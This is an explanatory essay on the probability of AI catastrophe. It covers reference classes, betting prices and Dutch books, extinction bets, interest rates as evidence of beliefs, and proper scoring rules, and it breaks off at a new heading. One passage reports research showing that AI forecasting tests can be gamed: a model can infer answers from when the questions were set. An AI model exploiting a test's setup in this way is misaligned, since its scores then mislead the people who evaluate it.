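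A subjectivist can avoid choosing a reference class by allowing any coherent credence. Hájek calls such accounts "no-theory theories", because they leave it obscure why a probability should guide anybody's actions. If the subjectivist adds that credences should follow known frequencies, they must again choose a class. Devanesan (2023) similarly argues in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* that calling a patient's risk a credence doesn't tell the doctor which facts about the patient should determine it.

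Hájek's remedy is to treat conditional probability as basic. On this view, extinction has a probability only given some description of the situation, and different descriptions can give it different probabilities without contradiction. That removes the puzzle about which figure is the real one. He concedes that the remedy doesn't tell anyone which description to act on.

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argue that statistical tools can greatly reduce the reference class problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, as a hospital or an insurer does. But they hold that these tools cannot solve it for a single case, and extinction caused by AI is a single case.

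### Numbers as grounds for policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor cite the lack of a good reference class in arguing against using forecasts of AI extinction to justify public policy. They do not object in principle to giving unique events probabilities, or to forecasting AI extinction as an academic activity, and they think such forecasts may help companies.

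Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government must be able to explain the probabilities it relies on when it restricts the release of AI models, because a liberal state should not limit freedom on the basis of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. Published odds for the Kentucky Derby need no such explanation, since people can ignore them but cannot opt out of government restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways a forecaster could convince a sceptic: pointing to past cases, deriving the probability from a trusted theory, or showing a record of good forecasts.

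Narayanan and Kapoor treat the quality of past cases as a matter of degree. An insurer's estimate of a driver's risk might vary by 20% with the choice of data, which is accurate enough to sell insurance. Comparable cases are harder to find for political events. When Greece seemed likely to leave the euro in 2015, a forecaster could have compared its exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. For AI extinction, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor object that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

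Theory can supplement frequencies, as it does for asteroid impacts. Astronomers have records of thousands of small impacts. They can use these to work out how frequency falls as size increases, and so estimate the frequency of impacts larger than any they have observed. Nuclear test data and some physics then indicate how big an asteroid would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Researchers have estimated how much computing AGI might need by comparing it with the human brain, but these estimates rest on much shakier assumptions and do not address whether AGI could be controlled.

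That leaves the forecaster's record, but a good record on one kind of question may not justify trust on a very different one. If someone with an excellent record on elections predicted that aliens would land within a year, few people would start to expect aliens. Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI extinction just as far from the questions on which forecasters have earned their reputations. They also calculate that exaggerating the probability of very rare events barely affects a forecaster's ordinary score, and they doubt that reciprocal scoring (rewarding forecasters for predicting one another) solves this problem. After months of trying to persuade each other, a quarter of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave extinction a probability of at least 12%, and another quarter gave it 0.25% or less.

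Several replies defend a point that Narayanan and Kapoor already largely accept. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, has argued that there is nothing wrong in principle with probabilities for unique events, which is a good answer to von Mises. Other defenders mention the success of forecasters before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Metaculus users gave an invasion a 34% chance in mid-December and 70% by 11 February, while some commentators were still ruling it out. But wars between neighbours have many precedents, and the question resolved within months, so that success is weak evidence about forecasts of extinction.

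Another reply is that numbers communicate better than words. When 23 NATO officers explained what they understood by common expressions of likelihood, their answers differed widely. Numbers can also expose a contradiction. Suppose a sceptic puts AI extinction at one in a million but would raise this to one in a thousand after an AI-enabled cyberattack that cut off America's electricity for a day. If the sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance, extinction by that route alone has a probability of

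0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

or one in 100,000, ten times the original figure. Nobody could have found this mistake in the word "negligible". The reply does count against Narayanan and Kapoor where they propose to drop the numbers and let experts state their fears in words. It leaves their main argument alone, because a clear and consistent guess may still be a guess. Numbers don't always communicate well either. They recall that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist with a 15% probability of doom, which bewildered experts.

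Their list of three ways to convince a sceptic is also too short. Carlsmith's six premises give a sceptic definite claims to dispute, although they are neither a count of past cases nor a deduction from an established theory. The percentages attached to them are still judgments, but a government could explain to the public why it thinks companies would deploy unsafe systems under competitive pressure. That explanation would be a better justification than a survey median.

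The strongest reply is that governments have to act on some view of the risk, whether or not anyone can justify a number. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. One reader asked why the policies should not also have to do more good than harm if the risk is high. In practice, Narayanan and Kapoor's rule treats an unknown risk much like a small one. A householder who applied it to fire would buy no insurance, because insurance is a waste of money if the risk of fire is negligible.

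They defend this by putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. That is a respectable political principle, and someone can hold it without any view about how likely extinction is. But they also say that restricting AI development would probably make extinction more likely. This is itself a forecast about an event with no precedent, so a sceptic could ask them for the past cases, theory or track record behind it.

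## Can a betting price stand in for a frequency?

In the 1920s, Ramsey and de Finetti independently argued that a probability can be meaningful for a single case if a person has to act on it, whereas frequentists require many cases.

Ramsey thought we can measure how strongly people believe something by how they would act on it. One of his examples is a traveller at a crossroads who isn't sure which road to take and could walk across a field to ask. Suppose the wrong road would waste an hour. A traveller who is 75% sure of the road has a 25% chance of losing that hour, an expected loss of 15 minutes, and so should spend up to 15 minutes on asking. If we see that the traveller's limit is 15 minutes, we can infer the 75% without using a frequency.

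De Finetti took the probability from the price you would name for a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. After you name the price, an opponent decides whether to buy the ticket from you or sell it to you. You may have to buy at a price that is too high or sell at one that is too low, so the safest price is the one at which you don't mind which side you get. The method works even for whether there was life on Mars a billion years ago, provided somebody will reveal the answer and pay the winner.

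### A sure loss

Suppose a forecaster prices a ticket on AGI by the end of 2028 at 0.25 and, perhaps on another day, a ticket on AGI by the end of 2030 at 0.20. An opponent who sells the forecaster the first ticket and buys the second from them receives a net 0.05 up front.

| When AGI arrives | Opponent pays out on the 2028 ticket | Opponent collects on the 2030 ticket | Opponent's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
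| By the end of 2028 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| In 2029 or 2030 | 0 | 1 | 1.05 |
| Later or never | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

The forecaster loses at least 0.05 to the opponent in every case, which makes this set of bets a Dutch book. It is possible because if AGI arrives by 2028, it has also arrived by 2030, so the second ticket pays whenever the first does and cannot be worth less than the first.

An opponent can exploit any breach of the addition rule in the same way. If two events can't both happen, a ticket on each pays, in total, the same as a single ticket on "one or the other". Suppose the forecaster prices the separate tickets at a and b, and the combined ticket at c. If c is less than a + b, the opponent buys the combined ticket, sells the forecaster the other two, and keeps a + b − c. If c is greater, the opponent reverses the trades. A negative price, or a price other than 1 for a certainty, guarantees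 the forecaster a loss even more directly.

The converse theorem is that nobody can make a Dutch book against a forecaster whose prices obey the rules of probability. To prove it, we treat the prices as probabilities and calculate the forecaster's expected gain. Each bet at those prices has an expected gain of zero, so any finite set of them does too. The expected gain is a weighted average of the gains in the possible outcomes, and it would be negative if the forecaster lost in all of them, so there must be at least one outcome in which the forecaster does not lose.

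According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, people usually conclude that a person's credences, or degrees of belief, should satisfy the axioms of probability. One objection is that a forecaster can refuse to bet, or may never meet an opponent cunning enough to take the money. The best answer is that the lost money is only a symptom. The forecaster has valued one ticket above a second that pays out whenever the first does, which would be a mistake even if nobody ever traded.

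Many different sets of prices are coherent. Our forecaster could repair the two prices by raising the second to 0.30 or by cutting the first to 0.01, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either repair. Coherence also cannot settle the dispute between superforecasters and experts over extinction. Someone who dealt with both groups could buy a one-dollar ticket from a superforecaster for 0.38 cents, sell it to an expert for 3 cents and keep the difference, but this would show only that the two disagree.

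### How frequencies inform belief

De Finetti's theory of exchangeability explains why people should learn from frequencies. A person treats a series of events as exchangeable if their probability for any pattern of results depends only on the number of successes, not their order. With a bent coin, for example, they would give heads-heads-tails the same probability as tails-heads-heads. Exchangeability describes the person's opinions and does not assume that the coin has a true probability.

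De Finetti proved that if the series could continue indefinitely, such a person must bet as if the coin had a fixed but unknown chance of landing heads. Their probability for a particular sequence with k successes in n trials has the form

∫ θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(θ)

where θ stands for the possible values of the unknown chance and μ for how the person spreads their credence over those values.

As results come in, the person's credence moves towards the values of θ that fit them. Suppose one person starts at 50%, with credence spread evenly over all values, and another starts at 90%, about as firmly as if they had seen nine successes in ten trials. After 30 successes in 100 trials, the first person's probability of success on the next trial is 31/102, or 30%, and the second's is 39/110, or 35%. The gap between them has shrunk from 40 percentage points to about five. A frequentist would say they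 are both approaching the true probability, while de Finetti could say that two people with different opinions have learned from the same evidence.

This helps only if the forecaster has a series of events to learn from. One of the formulas that Freitas-Groff considered for threatening inventions, 1 / (n + 2), is the first person's rule after n trials without a success. To apply it to AI, a forecaster must regard AI as exchangeable with the earlier inventions, meaning that swapping AI with any one of them would not change the probability of any pattern of disasters. Anyone who thinks AI is more dangerous than the others does not regard them as exchangeable, and de Finetti's theorem does not show that they should. The reference class problem therefore remains, as the question of which events a forecaster regards as exchangeable.

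A short series of trials may not help either. After a single failure, the two people above would give the next trial probabilities of 33% and 82%, which are further apart than their original ones.

### Tickets on the end of the world

Without a useful series, a forecaster of AI catastrophe still has the betting price, but the price works badly for this event. Since nobody could collect the winnings, a self-interested buyer would pay nothing for a ticket on human extinction, even with a credence of 50%. (Any reward that vanishes along with humanity has the same defect.)

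AGI could distort prices without killing anyone, because it might change what money is worth to the winner. Let p be a buyer's credence, x the price, and m the value of an extra dollar if the event happens, relative to its value if the event doesn't happen. The buyer gains 1 − x with probability p and loses x otherwise, so the highest price worth paying satisfies

p × m × (1 − x) = (1 − p) × x

which gives

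x = pm / (pm + 1 − p)

The price equals the credence only if m is 1. A buyer who is 50% sure of AGI by 2030, and expects it to make everyone so rich that an extra dollar will be worth a tenth as much, should pay no more than 9 cents for a one-dollar ticket. Another buyer is also 50% sure but expects to lose their job and share in none of the gains. If a dollar would then be worth three times as much to them, they should pay up to 75 cents, because the ticket works as insurance. Someone who saw only the two prices would think the buyers disagreed about when AGI will arrive.

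The price of a bet on a distant event can also stay wrong because traders would earn too little by correcting it. Suppose a market prices AI extinction by 2100 at 3%, and a trader is certain that it won't happen. The trader can pay 97 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar in 2101 if there is no extinction, a total return of about 3% over 74 years. At an interest rate of 2.75% above inflation, the same money would grow more than sevenfold.

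Few people can stake enough to move a large market. The size of the stake also affects how well a betting price measures a person's credence. People have little reason to think hard about the price when the stake is tiny, but when it is large they have to consider how badly they would miss the money, so the price no longer measures credence alone.

### Paying the pessimist first

One fix is to pay the pessimist in advance. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Yudkowsky, who fears that AI will destroy humanity. Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* sets out the terms. Caplan paid $100 at once, and Yudkowsky must return $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that is not aligned with human values has ended the world by 1 January 2030. The world has not ended if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface. Caplan also wins if someone deliberately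 ends the world with an AGI under their own control.

We might expect to read Yudkowsky's credence from these terms. He repays twice what he received, so with no interest he breaks even if the world has a 50% chance of ending. But he has the use of the money for 13 years. If he could earn a rate r above inflation, he breaks even when

200 × (1 − p) = 100 × (1 + r)¹³

At 2% a year, this gives a p of 35%. At 5.5% it gives almost exactly zero, so Caplan sees the deal mainly as a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%. Someone who would otherwise borrow on a credit card should take Yudkowsky's side even if they are sure the world will survive. Yudkowsky also had a motive unrelated to the odds, which was to exploit Caplan's record of never losing a public bet to keep the world in existence.

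*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a bet with a pessimist, Greg Colbourn, who received $250 and must repay $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same date as in the first bet. Because he has to double the money in under four years, he needs a credence of about 46% to break even at a 2% interest rate. The shorter term makes this bet more informative than the first, but it still shows only that Colbourn would accept one side at one price. De Finetti's method requires a price at which someone would accept either side.

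The lender must also trust the pessimist to repay. A pessimist who spends the money may be unable to repay it, and one who keeps it safe in a bank gains little from receiving it early. The risk of default hardly matters for $250, but someone who lent $250,000 would want collateral.

Caplan adds that he has never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their last years, as he thinks they should if they took their own view seriously. Whether he is right depends on how likely they think extinction is. Someone who gives extinction within four years a 10% chance expects to escape a tenth of their repayments, which is like a discount of about 2.6% a year on the loan. That is too small to make most consumer borrowing a bargain, and they would probably still have to repay. At 50% the discount is about 16% a year, and Caplan's challenge is much harder to answer. The challenge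 doesn't apply to the median expert in the 2022 tournament, who put the chance at 3% for the rest of the century.

### Reading beliefs from interest rates

Another repair looks at how much people save instead of asking them to bet. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that people who expect AI to make them very rich have less reason to save, and that the same is true of people who expect AI to kill them. If either belief spread, lenders would become scarcer and the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, would rise. The standard formula is named after the same Frank Ramsey:

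r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate. ρ measures people's impatience, including their chance of dying, and σ measures how strongly they want to spread consumption evenly over time. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

In an earlier essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish fed an AI forecast into a fuller version of this model. The forecast gave transformative AI a 2% chance of arriving each year until 2030, rising in steps to 4%. It also gave a 15% chance of human extinction and an 85% chance of 30% annual growth if transformative AI arrived. The model's 30-year real interest rate was 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if transformative AI was impossible. The actual US rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or investors were badly wrong, in which case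 anyone who bet on rising rates could expect to profit.

By 31 March 2026 the rate had reached 2.75%, according to the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). Halperin considered this far too low for investors to be expecting 30% growth soon, though he thought it would be hard to detect if they expected 5%.

People who bet in 2022 that interest rates would rise made money, but probably not because investors had come to share their view of AI. Many estimates of the natural rate, the real interest rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed, have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. But in "Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?", Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) added up the natural rate's movements in the three-day periods around AI news and found a total fall of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points.

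Even a clear rise in interest rates would not show whether investors expected AI to bring extinction or abundance. In Chow and colleagues' model, increasing the chance that transformative AI causes extinction from 0% to 100% raises the interest rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) shows that in a standard model "doom" and "bliss" have identical effects on asset prices, because extra money is useless to people who are dead or who can already have anything they want.

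The updated version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) covers 30 releases of major AI models from November 2022 to December 2025. Interest rates on long-term government bonds fell around these releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus users expected general AI sooner. The simplest interpretation is that investors came to expect slower growth, or a lower chance of catastrophe or extreme abundance.

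*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* suggests another explanation, which is that good news about AI makes government debt safer because faster growth would help the government repay it. Investors would then accept a lower interest rate even while expecting more growth. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, adds that rates moved in one direction after releases of closed models and in the other after releases of open models, which anyone can download and modify. There is fairly good evidence that investors react to AI, but much weaker evidence about what they have come to believe.

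Critics also question the basic theory. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI brings goods that nobody can buy today, such as treatments that add decades to life, people might save more to afford them. Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) finds a different reason for rates to rise. If the rich will control more of the AI labour that replaces human workers, households will compete for wealth before that labour arrives.

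The most damaging criticism is that investors have little reason to correct a wrong interest rate. If a company's shares are too cheap, a few well-informed investors can buy them and profit when others notice. An investor who foresees extinction profits from rising rates only if other people come to agree while there is still time to spend the money. Otherwise the investor can only save less, and tens of millions of people would have to do that to move world interest rates. A reader of Chow, Halperin and Mazlish remarked in *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* that no financial analyst will be paid to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%.

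Chow and colleagues reply that this excuse works only if the catastrophe is very sudden and investors fail to see it coming. That reply is reasonable for explosive growth, which would probably give investors some warning. They also point out that someone who borrows and spends now benefits even if rates never rise. This is correct for an individual, but one person's borrowing doesn't move the rate. Low rates are decent evidence that most savers don't expect explosive growth soon. They are much weaker evidence about what the best-informed people expect, and weaker still about extinction.

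### Prices on AGI and explosive growth

Prices are most informative about AI events that resolve soon and leave the value of money unchanged, such as a company releasing a model by March. Even then, if traders bet to make their money grow as fast as possible in the long run, the price is an average of their credences weighted by wealth, not an ordinary average. For example, a trader with $900 and a credence of 10% and another with $100 and a credence of 90% would produce a price of 18%.

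A betting price is harder to interpret when the event would transform the economy, as a recent private bet shows. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 on explosive growth against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and one other. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, American output per person is at least 15% above its highest level up to a year earlier. The published terms, *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), give the implied probability as 20%, because MacAskill's side puts up a fifth of the total.

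Nobody involved needs to have a credence of 20%. If a dollar would be worth the same with or without explosive growth, MacAskill's side should have a credence above 20% and Moll's side below it. If explosive growth would halve the value of a dollar to them, the threshold rises to 33%. MacAskill's case is more complicated because, if he wins, Moll will give the $40,000 to a charity working on AI safety or related risks. The value of that donation to MacAskill depends on how much such a charity could still achieve after explosive growth had begun.

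The bet's terms deal with some of the usual problems. The stakes rise with inflation, and the bet pays out as soon as the official figures show a qualifying quarter. Nobody has to put up money in advance, so the parties can invest it in the meantime, but each has to trust the others to pay.

The 20% does not measure how likely AI is to transform the world by 2033, because extinction would not count as growth. Someone who gave extinction a 30% chance and explosive growth a 10% chance would be on Moll's side of the bet, along with people who expect little to change.

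Prices on human extinction can be wrong without anyone having a reason to correct them. In September 2024 a Manifold page, *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, listed two play-money questions on whether AI would wipe out humanity by 2030, one at 7% and the other at 12%. Ordinarily, a trader could buy at 7%, sell at 12% and keep the difference whatever happened. But the 12% question was due to be cancelled in 2027, with all stakes returned, and a share bought at 7% would pay out only if humanity had been wiped out.

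## How do scoring rules reward honest probabilities?

If somebody scores a forecast once the outcome is known, the forecaster doesn't need an opponent to bet against. The scoring rule has to give forecasters no reason to report a number other than their credence.

The obvious choice, the distance between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), fails this test. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, give the example of a forecaster with a credence of 0.6. An honest report has an expected penalty of

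0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48

Suppose a score penalises a forecast by its distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster with a credence of 60% expects a penalty of 0.48 if she reports 0.6, 0.47 if she reports 0.65, and 0.40 if she reports 1. Likewise, anyone with a credence below 50% minimises the expected penalty by reporting 0. Under this score, the superforecasters and experts of 2022 would all have done best to answer 0% on both olympiad gold and extinction, and their answers would not have shown that they disagreed.

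The Brier score squares the distance between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster whose credence is 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 for reporting 0.6 and 0.2425 for reporting 0.65, so shading the number upward increases the expected penalty. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters always expect their best score from reporting their actual credence, and strictly proper if they expect a worse score from any other report.

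### The proofs

Suppose a forecaster has credence p and reports x. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x²

and its derivative with respect to x is

−2p(1 − x) + 2(1 − p)x = 2(x − p)

Under the Brier score, a forecaster who has credence p in an event and reports x has an expected penalty of p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x², which equals p(1 − p) + (x − p)². Only the second term depends on x, so the expected penalty is smallest at x = p. A report 0.05 away from the forecaster's credence adds 0.0025 to the expected penalty, whatever the credence is.

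For the log score, where higher is better, the expected score and its derivative are

p ln x + (1 − p) ln(1 − x)

p/x − (1 − p)/(1 − x) = (p − x) / (x(1 − x))

The derivative is positive below p and negative above it, so the expected score is highest at x = p.

In both proofs, p is only the forecaster's own credence. Neither proof requires the event to have a true probability or to belong to a series of trials, so both work as well for the first olympiad gold as for a coin toss. Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, likewise defines a proper rule by the probabilities the forecaster believes. Properness therefore doesn't guarantee good judgment, because someone who is 99% sure that aliens will land next year also expects the best score from reporting 99%.

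### Scoring the olympiad forecasts

The table scores the tournament's forecasts of AI olympiad gold by July 2025, along with an uninformed 50%.

| Forecast | Brier, since it happened | Log, since it happened | Brier, if it had not | Log, if it had not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2.3% | 0.955 | −3.77 | 0.001 | −0.02 |
| Experts, 8.6% | 0.835 | −2.45 | 0.007 | −0.09 |
| Uninformed, 50% | 0.250 | −0.69 | 0.250 | −0.69 |

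The experts scored better than the superforecasters under both rules, but an uninformed forecast of 50% would have scored better than either group. If AI had not won gold, the superforecasters would have scored very slightly better than the experts.

On a single yes-or-no question, the two rules rank forecasters in the same order, because both scores improve as a forecaster gives more probability to what happened. The rankings can differ when scores are combined over several questions. Suppose Ana gave olympiad gold a 2.3% chance, as the superforecasters did, and Ben gave it 8.6%, as the experts did. On another event that also happened, Ana gave 80% and Ben 50%.

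| | Total Brier score | Total log score |
|---|---|---|
| Ana (2.3% and 80%) | 0.995 | −4.00 |
| Ben (8.6% and 50%) | 1.085 | −3.15 |

Ana wins under the Brier score and Ben under the log score. The Brier penalty for one question cannot exceed 1, so Ana's penalty for her bad miss on the olympiad was only 0.12 higher than Ben's. The log score has no such limit, and a forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens gets a score of minus infinity.

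Greenberg, who designed an app for practising forecasts, objects to the log score because one or two terrible predictions can outweigh all of a person's other predictions. For forecasts of catastrophes, this may be an advantage. If a forecaster gives a probability of one in a thousand to a disaster that then happens, the Brier score is 0.998. If the forecaster had said one in a million, it would be 0.999998, which is almost the same even though the probability is a thousand times lower. The log score would fall from −6.9 to −13.8.

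### A score as a collection of bets

A 1989 theorem by Mark Schervish explains where these differences come from. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, introduces it with the example of Alice, who is deciding whether to take an umbrella. If it rains, she loses 4 without an umbrella and 1 with one. If it stays dry, she loses 2 for carrying it and nothing for leaving it at home. She should take it if her credence in rain is above 40%. Credences of 50% and 90% lead her to the same choice, so a score based on this decision alone would rate them equally, which would make it proper but not strictly proper.

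To make every difference in credence count, we can imagine a decision at every possible threshold. Suppose tickets that pay 1 if an event happens are on sale at every price q from 0 to 1, and a forecaster who reports x buys all those priced below x. If the event happens, the forecaster has missed a profit of 1 − q on each ticket priced above x. If it doesn't, they have lost q on each ticket priced below x. Adding these up with equal weight on every price gives

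event happens: ∫ₓ¹ (1 − q) dq = (1 − x)² / 2

event does not happen: ∫₀ˣ q dq = x² / 2

which is half the Brier score. If we instead give each price the weight 1/(q(1 − q)), the totals are −ln x and −ln(1 − x), which is the log score turned into a penalty. Apart from some uninteresting exceptions, every proper score is a weighted mixture of this kind, and it is strictly proper if almost every price has a positive weight.

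On the olympiad gold question, the superforecasters and the experts would have disagreed only about tickets priced between 2.3 and 8.6 cents, which the experts would have bought. Their Brier scores differ by 0.119, twice the profit the superforecasters would have missed on those tickets. The log score gives a one-cent ticket about 25 times as much weight as a fifty-cent ticket, which is why it penalized Ana's 2.3% so much more than the Brier score did.

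Levinstein concludes that the right score for a person depends on the decisions they expect to face. A homeowner who puts the chance of a fire at 1% will pay much more for insurance than one who puts it at 0.01%, so differences between low probabilities can matter. They stop mattering below some point, because nobody behaves differently at one in a million and one in ten million. By the same reasoning, a government that would pay for costly precautions against extinction from AI at 3% but not at 0.38% should want a score with plenty of weight between those figures. The Brier score gives that range less than 3% of its total weight.

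### Coherence without money

Scoring rules also give an argument for coherence that, unlike the Dutch book argument, involves no bets. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.2 in a claim A and 0.6 in its negation. These credences add up to 0.8, but they should add up to 1.

| Credences in A and not-A | Total Brier score if A is true | Total Brier score if A is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
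| 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.98 | 0.18 |

Whatever happens, 0.3 and 0.7 score better. A diagram shows why. If we plot each pair of credences as a point, the truth is either (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the coherent pairs form the straight line between those two points. The point on the line nearest to (0.2, 0.6) is (0.3, 0.7). By Pythagoras's theorem, moving there reduces the squared distance to both ends of the line by the square of the distance moved:

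0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02

The forecaster who assigned 0.25 to AGI by the end of 2028 and 0.20 to AGI by the end of 2030 could improve in the same way. Assigning 0.225 to both would earn a better total score whether AGI arrived by the end of 2028, in the next two years, or later.

De Finetti proved the result for the Brier score. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce used results of this kind to argue that incoherent credences are irrational because they are needlessly inaccurate. Predd and colleagues extended the theorem to every continuous, strictly proper score that adds up over a finite list of events. Under any such score, every incoherent set of forecasts has a coherent alternative that scores better whatever happens, while no other set always does at least as well as a coherent one. Their proof follows the diagram but replaces squared distance with a more general measure of distance that depends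 on the score. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, shows that a condition weaker than continuity is enough for the theorem to hold. According to Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014), in *Dominating countably many forecasts*, coherence in betting and coherence under a broad class of strictly proper scores are equivalent.

The argument depends on using a proper score. Levinstein describes drawing a ball at random from an urn that contains one red, one green and one blue ball. Under absolute distance, a person with a credence of 1/3 in each colour gets a total penalty of 4/3, while a person with a credence of 0 in all three gets 1. The second person's credences are incoherent, but they get the lower penalty whichever ball is drawn. A defender of the argument therefore has to explain why absolute distance, a natural measure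 of inaccuracy, is the wrong one.

Joyce later defended proper scores by arguing that, for any coherent set of credences, some possible evidence would make it the only rational set to hold, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011). If the score were improper, someone with certain coherent credences would expect a different set to score at least as well, and could rationally switch to it. Hájek has criticised this argument. Levinstein argues instead that proper scores measure how well a person's credences will serve them in decisions. That is a good reason to use proper scores, but his defence can't give coherence support independent of betting, because he assumes the person is coherent on the grounds that they would otherwise be open to a Dutch book.

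Even among proper scores, the choice of score affects which credences should replace the incoherent ones. Credences of 0.31 in A and 0.69 in not-A are certain to beat 0.2 and 0.6 under the Brier score, but they do worse under the log score if A is false. Credences of 0.3 and 0.7 win under both rules, but in other cases there may be no single replacement that wins under every reasonable score. Aaron Bronfman, who first raised the problem, thought that a person might then be entitled to keep their incoherent credences.

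Another objection is that the theorem can show that something is wrong with a pair of credences but is a poor guide to which one to change. Suppose someone knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and has a credence of 0.7 in heads but 0.6 in tails. The sensible correction is to lower the credence in tails to 0.3. But the corrected pair has a worse Brier score than the original if the coin lands tails, and every pair that scores better than the original however the coin lands changes the 0.7, the one number the person had good evidence for.

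The argument also assumes that a person's credences don't influence the event. This assumption is reasonable for a coin toss but less so for an AI catastrophe, because a published forecast may lead people to take precautions.

### Forecasts of dates

Many AI forecasts spread probability over dates. The usual score for them is the continuous ranked probability score. It takes the Brier score for the question "has it happened by time t?" and adds it up over every t:

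∫ (F(t) − H(t))² dt

F(t) is the forecaster's probability that the event has happened by time t, and H(t) is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. Lower scores are better. An honest report has the lowest expected Brier score at each t, so it also has the lowest expected total.

Suppose three people forecast the year of the first olympiad gold, which turned out to be 2025. Ana was certain of 2026, Ben was certain of 2035, and Cleo gave 50% each to 2025 and 2035. Counting in whole years, Ana scores 1 and Ben scores 10, because someone who is certain of one date scores the number of years by which they miss. Cleo's probability was wrong by half for ten years, so she scores

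10 × 0.5² = 2.5

Under the ranked score, Ana beats Cleo even though Ana had ruled out 2025, the correct year. Under the log score, Ana and Ben would both get minus infinity for ruling out 2025, while Cleo would get −0.69. The ranked score suits a reader who finds a near miss useful, such as a company planning for AI that may arrive a year early or late.

Someone who gives 25% to AGI "never" arriving can give at most 75% to its arriving by any date, even the year 3000. If AGI arrives in 2040 and the score has no end date, the penalty for the missing 25% will grow every year without limit. The scorer therefore has to set an end date and treat everything after it as "later or never".

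Superforecasters gave a 1.0% chance that Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. We can score these forecasts by adding up three Brier scores, one for each date. Without a "later or never" option, the probabilities would have been scaled up to 1.3%, 27.4% and 100%.

| Forecast | Total if he affirms it in 2040 | Total if he (or the substitute judge) has not by 2100 |
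|---|---|---|
| With "later or never" | 0.696 | 0.602 |
| Without it | 0.527 | 1.075 |

Leaving out the box improves the forecasters' score if AGI comes and makes it much worse if it doesn't, but neither change reflects their judgment.

Another bias comes from scoring only the questions that have already resolved. A question about whether something will happen by 2040 can resolve yes at any time, but it usually can't resolve no until 2040. Suppose one forecaster gives 30% to each of ten such questions and another gives 90%. By 2027 one event has happened. On that question, the forecaster who said 30% has a Brier score of 0.49 and the one who said 90% has 0.01. If three of the ten events have happened by 2040, their average scores over all ten questions will be 0.21 and 0.57, and the forecaster who said 30% will now rank higher.

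In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that some questions used to test AI forecasters can be answered without forecasting. In one set of questions about events that had resolved by January 2024, at least 3.8% had resolved early and needed no forecasting. In another set, at least 10% did. An AI system that knows the tester already has the answers can work some of them out. If asked in 2025 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, it could infer that the answer was no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

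The same bias could affect the 2022 tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 38 of its 172 questions had known outcomes when it analysed their accuracy. The olympiad question asked for the year AI would win gold, so if AI had not won by 2025, the question would have stayed open and the superforecasters would have received no credit for their doubts. Their 2.3% was still a bad miss, but counting only resolved milestones can make people who expected slow progress look worse than they will once the slower milestones resolve. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions on which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of scoring.

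### Rules that reward misreporting

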